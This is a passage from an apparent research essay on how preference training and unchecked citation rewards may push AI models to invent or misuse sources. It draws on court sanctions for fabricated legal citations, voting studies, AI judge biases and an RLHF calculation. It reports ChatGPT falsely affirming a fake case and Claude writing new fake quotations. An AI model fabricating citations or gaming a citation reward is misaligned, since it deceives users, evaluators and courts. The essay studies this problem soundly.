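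Differences between products are just as hard to attribute to training rewards. GPT-5's citation accuracy was 31% with ordinary search and 79% in deep research. OpenAI may have trained the deep-research version with a stricter reward, or it may have given that version more time to read. YouChat's deep research listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. A reward for looking well sourced could produce such a list, but so could a web page that displays every search result the model received.

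## Invented cases in court filings

The best-documented citation failure in court filings is the invented case, whereas AI search engines mostly err by citing real pages that don't support the claim. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited against their clients, and a judge who learns that one was invented may question the filing lawyer under oath and publish the answers. Some court orders therefore describe in detail how a bad citation got into a filing, which audits of search engines can't do.

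### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT instead, assuming it was a kind of search engine.

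In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) quoted the prompts that Schwartz, a lawyer, gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it answered in general terms without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. His filing cited six invented decisions.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. One of these, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, named three real judges, but its docket number belonged to an immigrant's case against the Attorney General, and its page reference led to a decision by a different court. The opinion began with a claim over a man's death, then described another man's claim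 that an airline had refused to let him board an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented opinion, Petersen v. Iran Air, cited itself as precedent.

Schwartz had failed to find the full text of Varghese but cited it anyway because he didn't believe ChatGPT could make up a case. When he later asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, it replied that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Castel found that Schwartz and the colleague who signed the filing had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others questioned them. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

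### More than 2,000 cases by October 2026

Charlotin's database held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, according to Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). By 19 October 2026 it held 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Most are American. Of the 1,600 cases recorded by June 2026, 1,116 were from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

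Charlotin doesn't try to cover every fake citation in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A case enters it only if someone notices the problem, the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and Charlotin or one of his readers finds the decision. He includes cases where the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material and leaves out mere allegations, although he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

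Lawyers whose cases appear in the database aren't always penalized. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. In Mercante v. Tarzia, decided that month, a lawyer had cited an invented case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), the judge found that he had violated Rule 11, the federal rule under which signing a filing is a promise that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry, but declined to punish him.

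People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers account for 587. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the lawyers' entries. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity. Roughly 30 to 40, or between a quarter and a third, mention a product sold to lawyers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), written when the worldwide count was just over 400, attributes the reported incidents largely to consumer chatbots.

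The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors by type and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Misrepresentation looks more common when counted by case instead of by error. Demir found that 933 of the 2,203 cases, or 42%, involved a real authority that didn't support the point.

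In late 2026, courts imposed harsher penalties, and some of the offenders were unexpected. Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November for neglecting clients and for filing a brief that cited four nonexistent cases. When the court asked her to explain, she filed a reply with invented quotations from five more. That month, a Delaware judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for false quotations. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Goble's *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* (2026). Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a nonexistent appeal and statements from fictitious people, after a law clerk had used an AI tool. An appeals court removed the judge from the case in October.

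### Fourteen of sixty cases

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many companies that the toy maker Flycatcher had sued for trademark infringement. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, looked up the citations and found at least thirteen cases that didn't exist and eight real ones that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull emailed him the list. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and couldn't verify everything, and asked MacMull to check his new draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

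In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision that came from a law firm's online article about the case. In August he submitted another brief, which cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The two page references he gave for it led to a criminal appeal and a dispute over the definition of a pet store. The real *Himmelstein* case had a different defendant, and Feldman had cited it correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

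Failla questioned him under oath that month. When she said that a quarter of his cases did not exist, he corrected the figure to "fourteen out of 60". He testified that he had found cases through Google, run some of his arguments through the research tool vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then run it through AI once more. He had not checked the citations himself. He said the automated checks had introduced the errors.

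Failla didn't believe that explanation. She concluded that AI had generated the false citations and that Feldman had never verified them. His word is the only evidence that the three rounds of AI review took place. If they did, they either missed fourteen invented cases or added some of them. An automatic checker that only compares a citation with the usual format could easily miss an invented case, since its citation can be perfectly formatted.

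In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's false citations. National Law Review (2026) reports that she later ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs for the work of uncovering and reporting them. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to point out each other's false citations.

### Asking Claude to fix the quotations

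In a personal injury case in Louisiana, the plaintiff's lawyer, Wilkins, used Claude to write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found that Claude had invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. The judge, Jerry Edwards, found seven quotations in it that the cited decisions didn't contain or that the brief misrepresented. Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 in an order of 18 May 2026, which is quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). According to The Straits Times, he also ordered Wilkins to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

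Unlike Schwartz, Wilkins knew that the chatbot had invented material, but he assumed that it could correct the quotations once told they were wrong. It needed the text of the decisions to do that, and it's unclear from the order whether it had the text. Without the text, the chatbot could only write another quotation from memory. Deleting the quotations or telling Wilkins that it couldn't verify them would have been better, but either would have left him with a weaker-looking brief.

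A lawyer in a suit over federal layoffs made a similar mistake at about the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a motion drafted with Claude contained "phantom" quotations, and that the lawyer blamed time pressure.

### Legal research tools

To address the problem of invented cases, legal research companies offered AI tools that search a database of real law before answering. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?*, comparing three products with GPT-4 without search.

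The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, 70 were about points where the law had changed or differed between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. People with legal training scored every answer by hand. A colleague who hadn't seen the first scores rated 48 of the answers again, and the two ratings agreed 85% of the time.

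An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false information, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
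| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Lexis+, Westlaw and Practical Law all hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Practical Law's rate was low largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. Of its complete answers, 46% were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+. Westlaw wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make an error.

Most of the published examples involve real law, so these percentages are not rates of fabricated citations. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual decision in Robers v. United States. In another answer, it presented the defendant's promise as the court's ruling. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. LexisNexis could still describe that citation as hallucination-free, since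 the link led to a real decision.

Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the product writes a statement first, then adds citations and filters out cases that are no longer good law. If so, the filter would remove the citation that could have warned readers but leave the false statement in place.

They ran these tests in spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version. But retrieval hasn't kept such errors out of court. Vaquill reports that in a 2026 appeal, United States v. Farris, a lawyer who had filed bad citations admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Demir, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that the rate of invented legal citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version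 of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Demir's own test measures whether a model will reject all the available sources when none fits. It uses 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (the point of law it decided) has been blanked out. The model chooses among five holdings or answers that none is right. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding among the choices with a similar one from another case.

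Six chatbot models chose a wrong holding in those passages, at rates from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, did so in only 30%, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the passages that had one. The chatbots were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models might do considerably better. The models also chose from a list, so the test shows whether they will use an unsupporting source but not whether they will invent one.

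### What filings reveal about training

The growing number of cases doesn't show that models have become more likely to invent citations. The number on record is roughly

filings written with AI × share with a bad citation × share caught × share recorded.

Charlotin's count of cases rose eightfold in the year to June 2026. That could happen with no change in the models if lawyers and litigants filed twice as many AI-written documents, courts and opponents caught twice the share of bad ones, and Charlotin heard about twice the share of those. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that cases worldwide declined in the second and third quarters of 2026, but either better models or more careful lawyers could explain that. Case dates also lag behind the models. Failla's decision, for example, came eight months after Feldman filed his first brief in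 June 2025.

The recorded mix of errors is also unreliable, because invented cases are easier to catch than unsupporting citations. Suppose a set of filings contains 100 fabricated citations and 300 unsupporting ones, and opponents catch 60 of the first kind and 30 of the second. The record would show twice as many fabricated citations as unsupporting ones, even though the filings contained three times as many unsupporting ones. The ratio of fabricated to misrepresented cases in LawDistrict's figures is also about two to one.

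A legal brief needs authorities, so the user asks for them, and a model that simply follows instructions will try to supply some. In Schwartz's conversation, ChatGPT cited no cases until he asked. If training had taught it to add citations to every legal argument, its first answer should have contained some. This is only slight evidence against a general habit of citing, because it comes from one conversation with an early version of ChatGPT. Training may still have rewarded ChatGPT for producing a citation on request when it should have said it knew of none.

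Demir thinks training encourages this because developers reward answering more than abstaining. The results fit that explanation, but the models tested differ in size, maker and design as well as rewards. Court records are even less informative about rewards, because most don't identify the tool, and when they name ChatGPT or Claude, the developer hasn't published what its training rewarded.

The filings do offer evidence of how invented citations can convince readers. Schwartz read ChatGPT's excerpts before he cited them, and later said they had convincing captions, judges from the right courts and detailed facts. Charlotin told AFP, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that legal citations are easy for AI to imitate because they follow a fixed format, and that no lawyer knows every past case. A person paid to compare two chatbot answers would see the same signs of reliability, probably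 with less legal knowledge and less at stake than a lawyer signing a brief. If that person didn't look the cases up, they could give an invented case as much credit as a real one.

Not every filing is good evidence that invented cases can fool a careful reader, because some lawyers never read what they filed. Wilkins didn't read his second draft, and the colleague who signed Schwartz's filing checked only its style. Court records also leave out the invented cases that lawyers noticed and deleted before filing. The Louisiana clerk's discovery is public only because Wilkins didn't learn from it, so nobody can tell from these records how often careful readers are fooled.

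## Whether evaluators reward citations that support nothing

A citation reward does little harm if the people or programs judging answers mark down bad citations. In the 2023 test of search engines, people rated the product with the most precise citations least useful, but that comparison included only four products. Better evidence comes from a website where thousands of people chose between pairs of answers.

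### Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Users asked any question they liked and saw answers from two anonymous models side by side, with clickable citations. They could pick either answer, call a tie or reject both, and they could vote at any time, even without opening a link. They cast 12,652 votes. The 13 models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. About a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or advice.

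To find out what the votes rewarded, Miroyan and colleagues used Bradley-Terry regression, which has the same formula as a reward model. Each model gets a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts the vote. They then added a term for some feature of the answers, such as the number of citations:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

Here *s* is a model's strength, *x* is the normalized difference between the two answers, and β is the coefficient. A positive β means voters favoured answers with more of the feature, after accounting for the two models' overall strength.

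The usual normalization for this method divides the difference between two counts by their sum. Nine citations against three gives (9 − 3) / 12 = 0.5, and so does six against two. It then rescales the results so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes. The coefficient is therefore the effect of a one-unit difference on this scale, not of one extra citation. Irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.273. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit ahead on irrelevant citations wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.273), or about 57%.

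| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | |

The last three rows come from a much smaller sample, because each claim had to be compared with its source. Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight types of question, and downloaded the cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims with links, then labelled each page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels. When a page was labelled irrelevant, it was often about a related subject, or the answer had inferred something the page didn't state. Most of these would count as unsupporting citations.

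Voters favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles were too broad or out of date for the question. Miroyan and colleagues therefore went a little too far when they concluded, in slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, that users are "not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources".

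### Other explanations for the votes

The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations are nearly equal, but the sample is too small to show that voters valued the two equally. With 800 votes, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least 0.14. The data would also fit coefficients of 0.35 for supporting citations and 0.20 for irrelevant ones. In that case, voters would have noticed support and given irrelevant citations only partial credit. The lack of a detected effect for contradicting citations is even harder to interpret, because there may have been too few of them to measure one.

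Labelling errors could also make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. If Gemini marked some good citations as irrelevant, the irrelevant group would get some of the credit that voters gave to good ones. The strictest checker that Goo and colleagues tested often made this mistake. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research finding that AI judges also often make the opposite mistake, accepting claims that the cited passage doesn't warrant. But that mistake wouldn't put good citations in the irrelevant group, so it can't explain why voters liked the citations there too.

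A more serious problem is that the votes provide only correlational evidence, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Longer answers win more often and have more room for citations of any kind. In an earlier analysis of 7,000 of the votes, Arena, which runs the site, found a coefficient of 0.234 for the number of citations, which remained significant when the regression included answer length and source type. But that analysis counted all citations together, and the later regression on irrelevant citations appears not to control for length, so part of its 0.273 coefficient may reflect a preference for longer answers.

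Irrelevant citations may also be more common in better answers. The regression controls for a model's general quality, but not for how hard it searched on a particular question. A harder search could turn up both better material for the answer and more irrelevant links.

Careless voting is a less likely explanation. Three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons and agreed with the users on 68% of those without ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If every question had one right answer and the experts and users were equally good at spotting it, 68% agreement would mean each was right about 80% of the time. Random mistakes push coefficients towards zero, so they would tend to hide a preference for citations. Some of the disagreements may not be mistakes, because only the user knew what the answer was for.

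Voters may even have had good reason to like irrelevant pages. Someone who asks which laptop to buy might welcome a link to a review site, even if the site doesn't support the sentence beside the link. A reward model trained on that person's vote would still learn to give higher scores to citations that don't support the text.

This excuse doesn't apply to fabricated citations, which are useless as further reading. Search Arena can't show how voters treat them, because Miroyan and colleagues left out conversations with links they couldn't download.

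### Experiments with random and broken links

Researchers can control for an answer's length by running an experiment that changes only the citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 Americans and showed them answers that Google's AI had written to nine queries, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers without references, and another, of 785 people, saw the same text with clickable links. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales. The links raised the average rating by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant increase.

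Each person in the group with links also saw some answers in which Li and Aral had replaced one link with a bad one. For five of the queries the bad link was broken, and for two it led to a real but irrelevant page. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.021 points, which was not significant. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but even those who got a bad link there showed no sign of noticing it.

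The result is fairly solid for broken links, because the margin of error is small enough to rule out one broken link cancelling the whole benefit of having references. For irrelevant links, the estimated loss was 0.009 points, give or take 0.13, so one irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit without the experiment detecting it. Li and Aral also changed only one link per answer, so they didn't test how people rate an answer whose sources are all bad.

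Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether random citations raise trust. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some participants got citations to pages that Google had found for the answer, and others got pages taken at random from other participants' questions. Valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with none. Random citations scored 0.268 points lower than valid ones, so they still raised trust by 0.126 points compared with none.

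Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. But the gap of 0.126 between the two groups being compared could easily be due to chance, given about 2,000 ratings in those groups. At face value, their figures suggest that random citations lose two-thirds of the trust benefit, so people do penalize them.

That penalty is puzzling because hardly anyone could have known that the citations were random. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to hover over it to see the address, which they did for fewer than 10% of the cited answers. To account for the whole penalty, each check would have had to lower the rating by almost three points. Yet the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, compared with about 8.1 for all cited answers. Differences between the people in the two groups probably explain much of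 the penalty, and they might also explain some of the benefit of valid citations.

The number of citations made little difference in this experiment. Answers with five citations averaged 8.17 and answers with one averaged 8.10, which suggests that a single citation can be enough to make an answer look sourced. A reward model trained on these ratings would score an answer higher for having one citation but add little for four more.

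Developers usually collect preferences by asking people to choose between answers, which neither experiment did. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked participants which response they found more trustworthy. Source attribution increased trust more than the other explanations they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored it for subjective questions.

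People check more carefully when checking is easy. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot in a web browser. The participants found cited answers more trustworthy but felt no need to check the citations. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a window showing the analysis behind a claim. Participants seemed to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. The design of a voting page could therefore determine whether votes reward or punish bad citations.

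### Researchers as voters

Experts with access to the sources don't simply vote for the answer with more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote between answers based on scientific literature. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in number of citations rose by one standard deviation, but rose by 1.8 points when its citations were spread more evenly over more sources.

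Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. These annotators also marked down answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. Answers with one standard deviation more of these mismatches lost about 10 points.

This seems to contradict Search Arena, where answers with more citations got more votes, but part of the conflict comes from how the researchers counted. Search Arena counted cited sources, while Hou and colleagues counted every citation, including repeats, and measured the variety of sources separately. Under their analysis, citing the same paper eight times would count against an answer, while citing a new paper would count against it as an extra citation but in its favor as added variety. The remaining difference could come from the voters, since scientists probably have less patience for padding than casual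 website visitors.

The researchers' votes don't show whether experts detect unsupporting citations, because Hou and colleagues didn't compare the cited papers with the claims. An expert can spot a mismatch between an answer's citations and its reference list without opening any source. An expert might catch every such mismatch and still accept a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

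### AI judges

An AI judge that sees only the answers can't check whether the cited sources support them. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open models, including one trained specifically to judge answers. On the SciArena data, all four preferred varied sources more strongly than the researchers did. On the smaller set, none showed the annotators' strong dislike of mismatched citations.

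Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had another work's link, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

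AI judges do penalize references that look wrong, which is evidence against the claim that any reference will do. But a well-formed invented reference doesn't look wrong, and the judges hardly reacted to a list of plausible titles with the wrong links. They also penalized wrong past years more than impossible future ones, which is odd if they were judging whether the references were real. Perhaps the past years made the sources look old.

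Other research has tested *authority cues*, which make an answer seem to have an expert or a source behind it. An invented reference can be such a cue. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces this work to *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), in which Chen and colleagues compared human and AI judges and found that authority cues could sway judges. Ye and colleagues later measured authority bias and eleven other biases in AI judges. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), appeals to authority raised the scores AI judges gave even when the prompt was written to counteract the effect.

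A developer may not notice this bias by reading the judge's explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 18 points more often when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as an unknown author's than when the labels were swapped. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels. The study tested labels rather than citations, so the size of the effect may not be the same for citations.

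AI judges are also imperfect substitutes for expert voters. The best one tested in *SciArena*, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the experts' preferences only 65.1% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a judge without access to the sources still has to evaluate a citation by how it looks.

### From votes to training

The voters' preferences can affect a model only if a developer trains on these votes or similar ones, or uses them to decide which model to release. Miroyan and colleagues published the Search Arena data for anyone to use, and in their conference slides they give Olmo 3 as an example of a model trained with it. They don't specify there whether Olmo's developers used the votes or only the questions. The questions alone wouldn't teach a model which answers people prefer.

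Public rankings could have a similar effect even if no model is trained on the votes. If a company tries several versions of a model and releases the one that people vote for most, it selects for whatever the voters like. When Arena adjusted its early search ranking for length, number of citations and type of source, the scores of the top six models all fell. So some of their lead was associated with these features, although that doesn't show that any company aimed for them.

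Arena has since added an optional ranking that includes factuality, because voters may not take the time to check facts. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each checkable claim in an answer is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and an answer that makes no checkable claims can't lose. By default, these results have a weight of 25% and human votes have 75%.

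Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims for this ranking, including over 700,000 from Search Arena. About 89% of the Search Arena claims were true, but the average answer made nearly ten claims, so it contained roughly one false claim. Across models, factuality had only a weak positive correlation with human preference.

Training on the combined results would give a developer a reason to make claims more accurate, but not necessarily to improve the citations. The agents check whether a claim is true but not whether the cited source supports it, so a true claim with an invented reference would normally score as well as the same claim with a real one.

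## Why an unchecked citation reward makes invention pay

Whether an unchecked citation reward produces more invention depends on how often the model cites real sources, how often it invents them, and the reward it gets for citing nothing. A calculation with three options (cite a real source, invent one, or cite nothing) shows how these factors combine.

### Three options and one formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually balances a high reward against staying close to the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and π(y) for the trained model's. Training looks for the π that maximizes

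average reward − b × KL(π, π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The number *b* sets how much that movement costs. The best possible π is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where r(y) is the answer's reward and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes b × log Z minus b times the divergence between π and the formula's answer, so it is highest when the two are the same. The result is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

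Suppose *b* is 0.5 and an answer earns 1 if it has any citation, real or invented, and 0 if it has none. The formula multiplies the starting probability of every citing answer by e², or 7.39, leaves the others alone, and rescales them all so that they add up to 1. Suppose also that on an obscure question the starting model cites a real source 1% of the time, invents one 20% of the time and cites nothing 79% of the time. The three weights become 0.07, 1.48 and 0.79. Dividing each by their total, 2.34, gives new probabilities of 3% for a real source, 63% for an invented one and 34% for no citation.

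| Question and reward | Real | Invented | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, before training | 25% | 5% | 70% |
| Familiar, any citation earns 1 | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Familiar, half of inventions caught and scored −2 | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| Obscure, before training | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| Obscure, any citation earns 1 | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| Obscure, half of inventions caught and scored −2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

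The unchecked reward treats invented and real citations equally, so on the obscure question there are 20 inventions for every real citation both before and after training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio whatever the value of *b*. The inventions added by training replace answers that used to cite nothing, much as guesses replace "I don't know" in Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination.

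The invented share of citations across both questions does rise slightly, from 49% to 53%, because the number of citations grows proportionally more for the obscure question.

A *b* of 0.5 is a strong penalty by current standards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and at that value the formula leaves almost no answers without a citation. Invented citations would appear in 95% of answers to the obscure question and 17% of answers to the familiar one. Some developers drop the penalty. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO without it and found that equally rewarded options don't keep their ratio, because the one that starts out most probable takes over. If each of the three options behaved like a single answer, training without the penalty would leave no invented citations in answers to the familiar question and put them in every answer to the obscure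 one.

### How much checking is enough

Now suppose a checker catches a share *q* of the inventions and scores them −2. An invention earns 1 if it slips through, so on average it earns

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q.

The average reward for invention is zero, the same as for citing nothing, when *q*, the share of inventions caught, is one third. Invention becomes more likely relative to citing nothing if *q* is lower, and less likely if it is higher. When half of the inventions are caught, the average reward is −0.5, which multiplies invention's starting probability by 0.37 instead of 7.39.

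If a caught invention scores −p, the break-even catch rate is 1/(1 + p). With no penalty, a developer would have to catch every invention to remove the incentive, while with a penalty of 9, catching a tenth would be enough. But a heavy penalty also falls on real citations that the checker wrongly flags. If the checker flags 15% of good references, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, a penalty of 9 would lower the average reward for a real citation to −0.5, and the model would learn to stop citing.

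Rad and colleagues give a weaker condition for learning. They treat each answer as either good or bad, and find that training improves a model whenever the checker passes good answers more often than bad ones. Under that condition, the checker's errors slow learning but don't reverse it. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted, depending on whether good or bad answers passed more often.

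When saying nothing is also an option, that condition isn't enough. A checker that catches 20% of inventions and never flags a real source meets it easily, but the rate of invention on the obscure question would still rise from 20% to 34%. Invention rises because both real and invented citations become more common relative to saying nothing, though real citations grow faster.

The rate of invention also depends on which inventions the checker misses. The 8% in the table assumes that every invention is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that the checker always catches one half of them and always misses the other half. The rate on the obscure question would then end at 46%, and nearly all the inventions would be the kind the checker misses. The program that Zhao and colleagues used, for example, could never label a reference fabricated if its title perfectly matched a real work. Random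 spot checks would therefore reduce invention much more than a fixed rule with the same catch rate.

### Why search changes the kind of failure

A model with search results can also cite a retrieved page that doesn't support the statement. This is usually easier than inventing a source, because the model can copy the address from its input, and only checking the page against the statement would catch the mistake.

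Suppose the starting model cites a supporting page 10% of the time, an unsupporting page 20% of the time and an invented page 5% of the time, and cites nothing the other 65%. The reward is still 1 per citation, except that an existence check catches every invented citation and scores it −2. With *b* at 0.5, invented citations almost disappear, while unsupporting citations rise from 20% to 52%.

Real products show a similar mix of failures. *Cited but Not Verified* reports that for the strongest models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed an AI judge's fact check. A reward that checks only for working links and matching topics would produce this pattern, but so would a model that searches well and summarizes badly.

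Search doesn't eliminate invention either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counts a link as invented if it is dead and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, has no record of it. By that measure, ten models and research agents invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Google's deep-research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. The paper suggests that OpenAI may restrict links to pages the agent visited, which would prevent invention even if the reward still favored it, but the paper's evidence can't confirm that OpenAI does this.

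At least one team designed its reward to discourage irrelevant citations. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that had to list the documents behind each answer. An AI judge scored how much of the necessary evidence those documents covered. The agent could maximize this score by listing everything it had retrieved, which Zhang and colleagues call "citation hacking", so they also subtracted points for redundant and irrelevant documents. They don't report a run without the deduction, so their paper is evidence only that designers expect the problem.

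### When optimization amplifies a bias

The three-option calculation is a special case of a theorem about a different fault. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied why models agree with users' false beliefs more often after preference training. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, they prove that the ideal trained model changes its frequency by

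p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here *p* is the behaviour's starting frequency, m₁ is the average of exp(r/b) among the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average among those that don't. Optimization amplifies the behaviour exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For invention on the obscure question, m₁ is 7.39, and m₀ is 1.08 because few of the other answers carry a citation. Invention therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.31 / 2.34, or 43 percentage points, from 20% to 63% as before.

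Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest deduction that stops a behaviour from growing, b × log(m₁/m₀). On the obscure question this is 0.96 points per invention, equivalent to catching 32% of inventions and deducting 3 points for each one caught. On the familiar question, catching 17% is enough. These rates are below one third because real citations also become more likely, which leaves less probability for invented ones, especially when the model knows many real sources.

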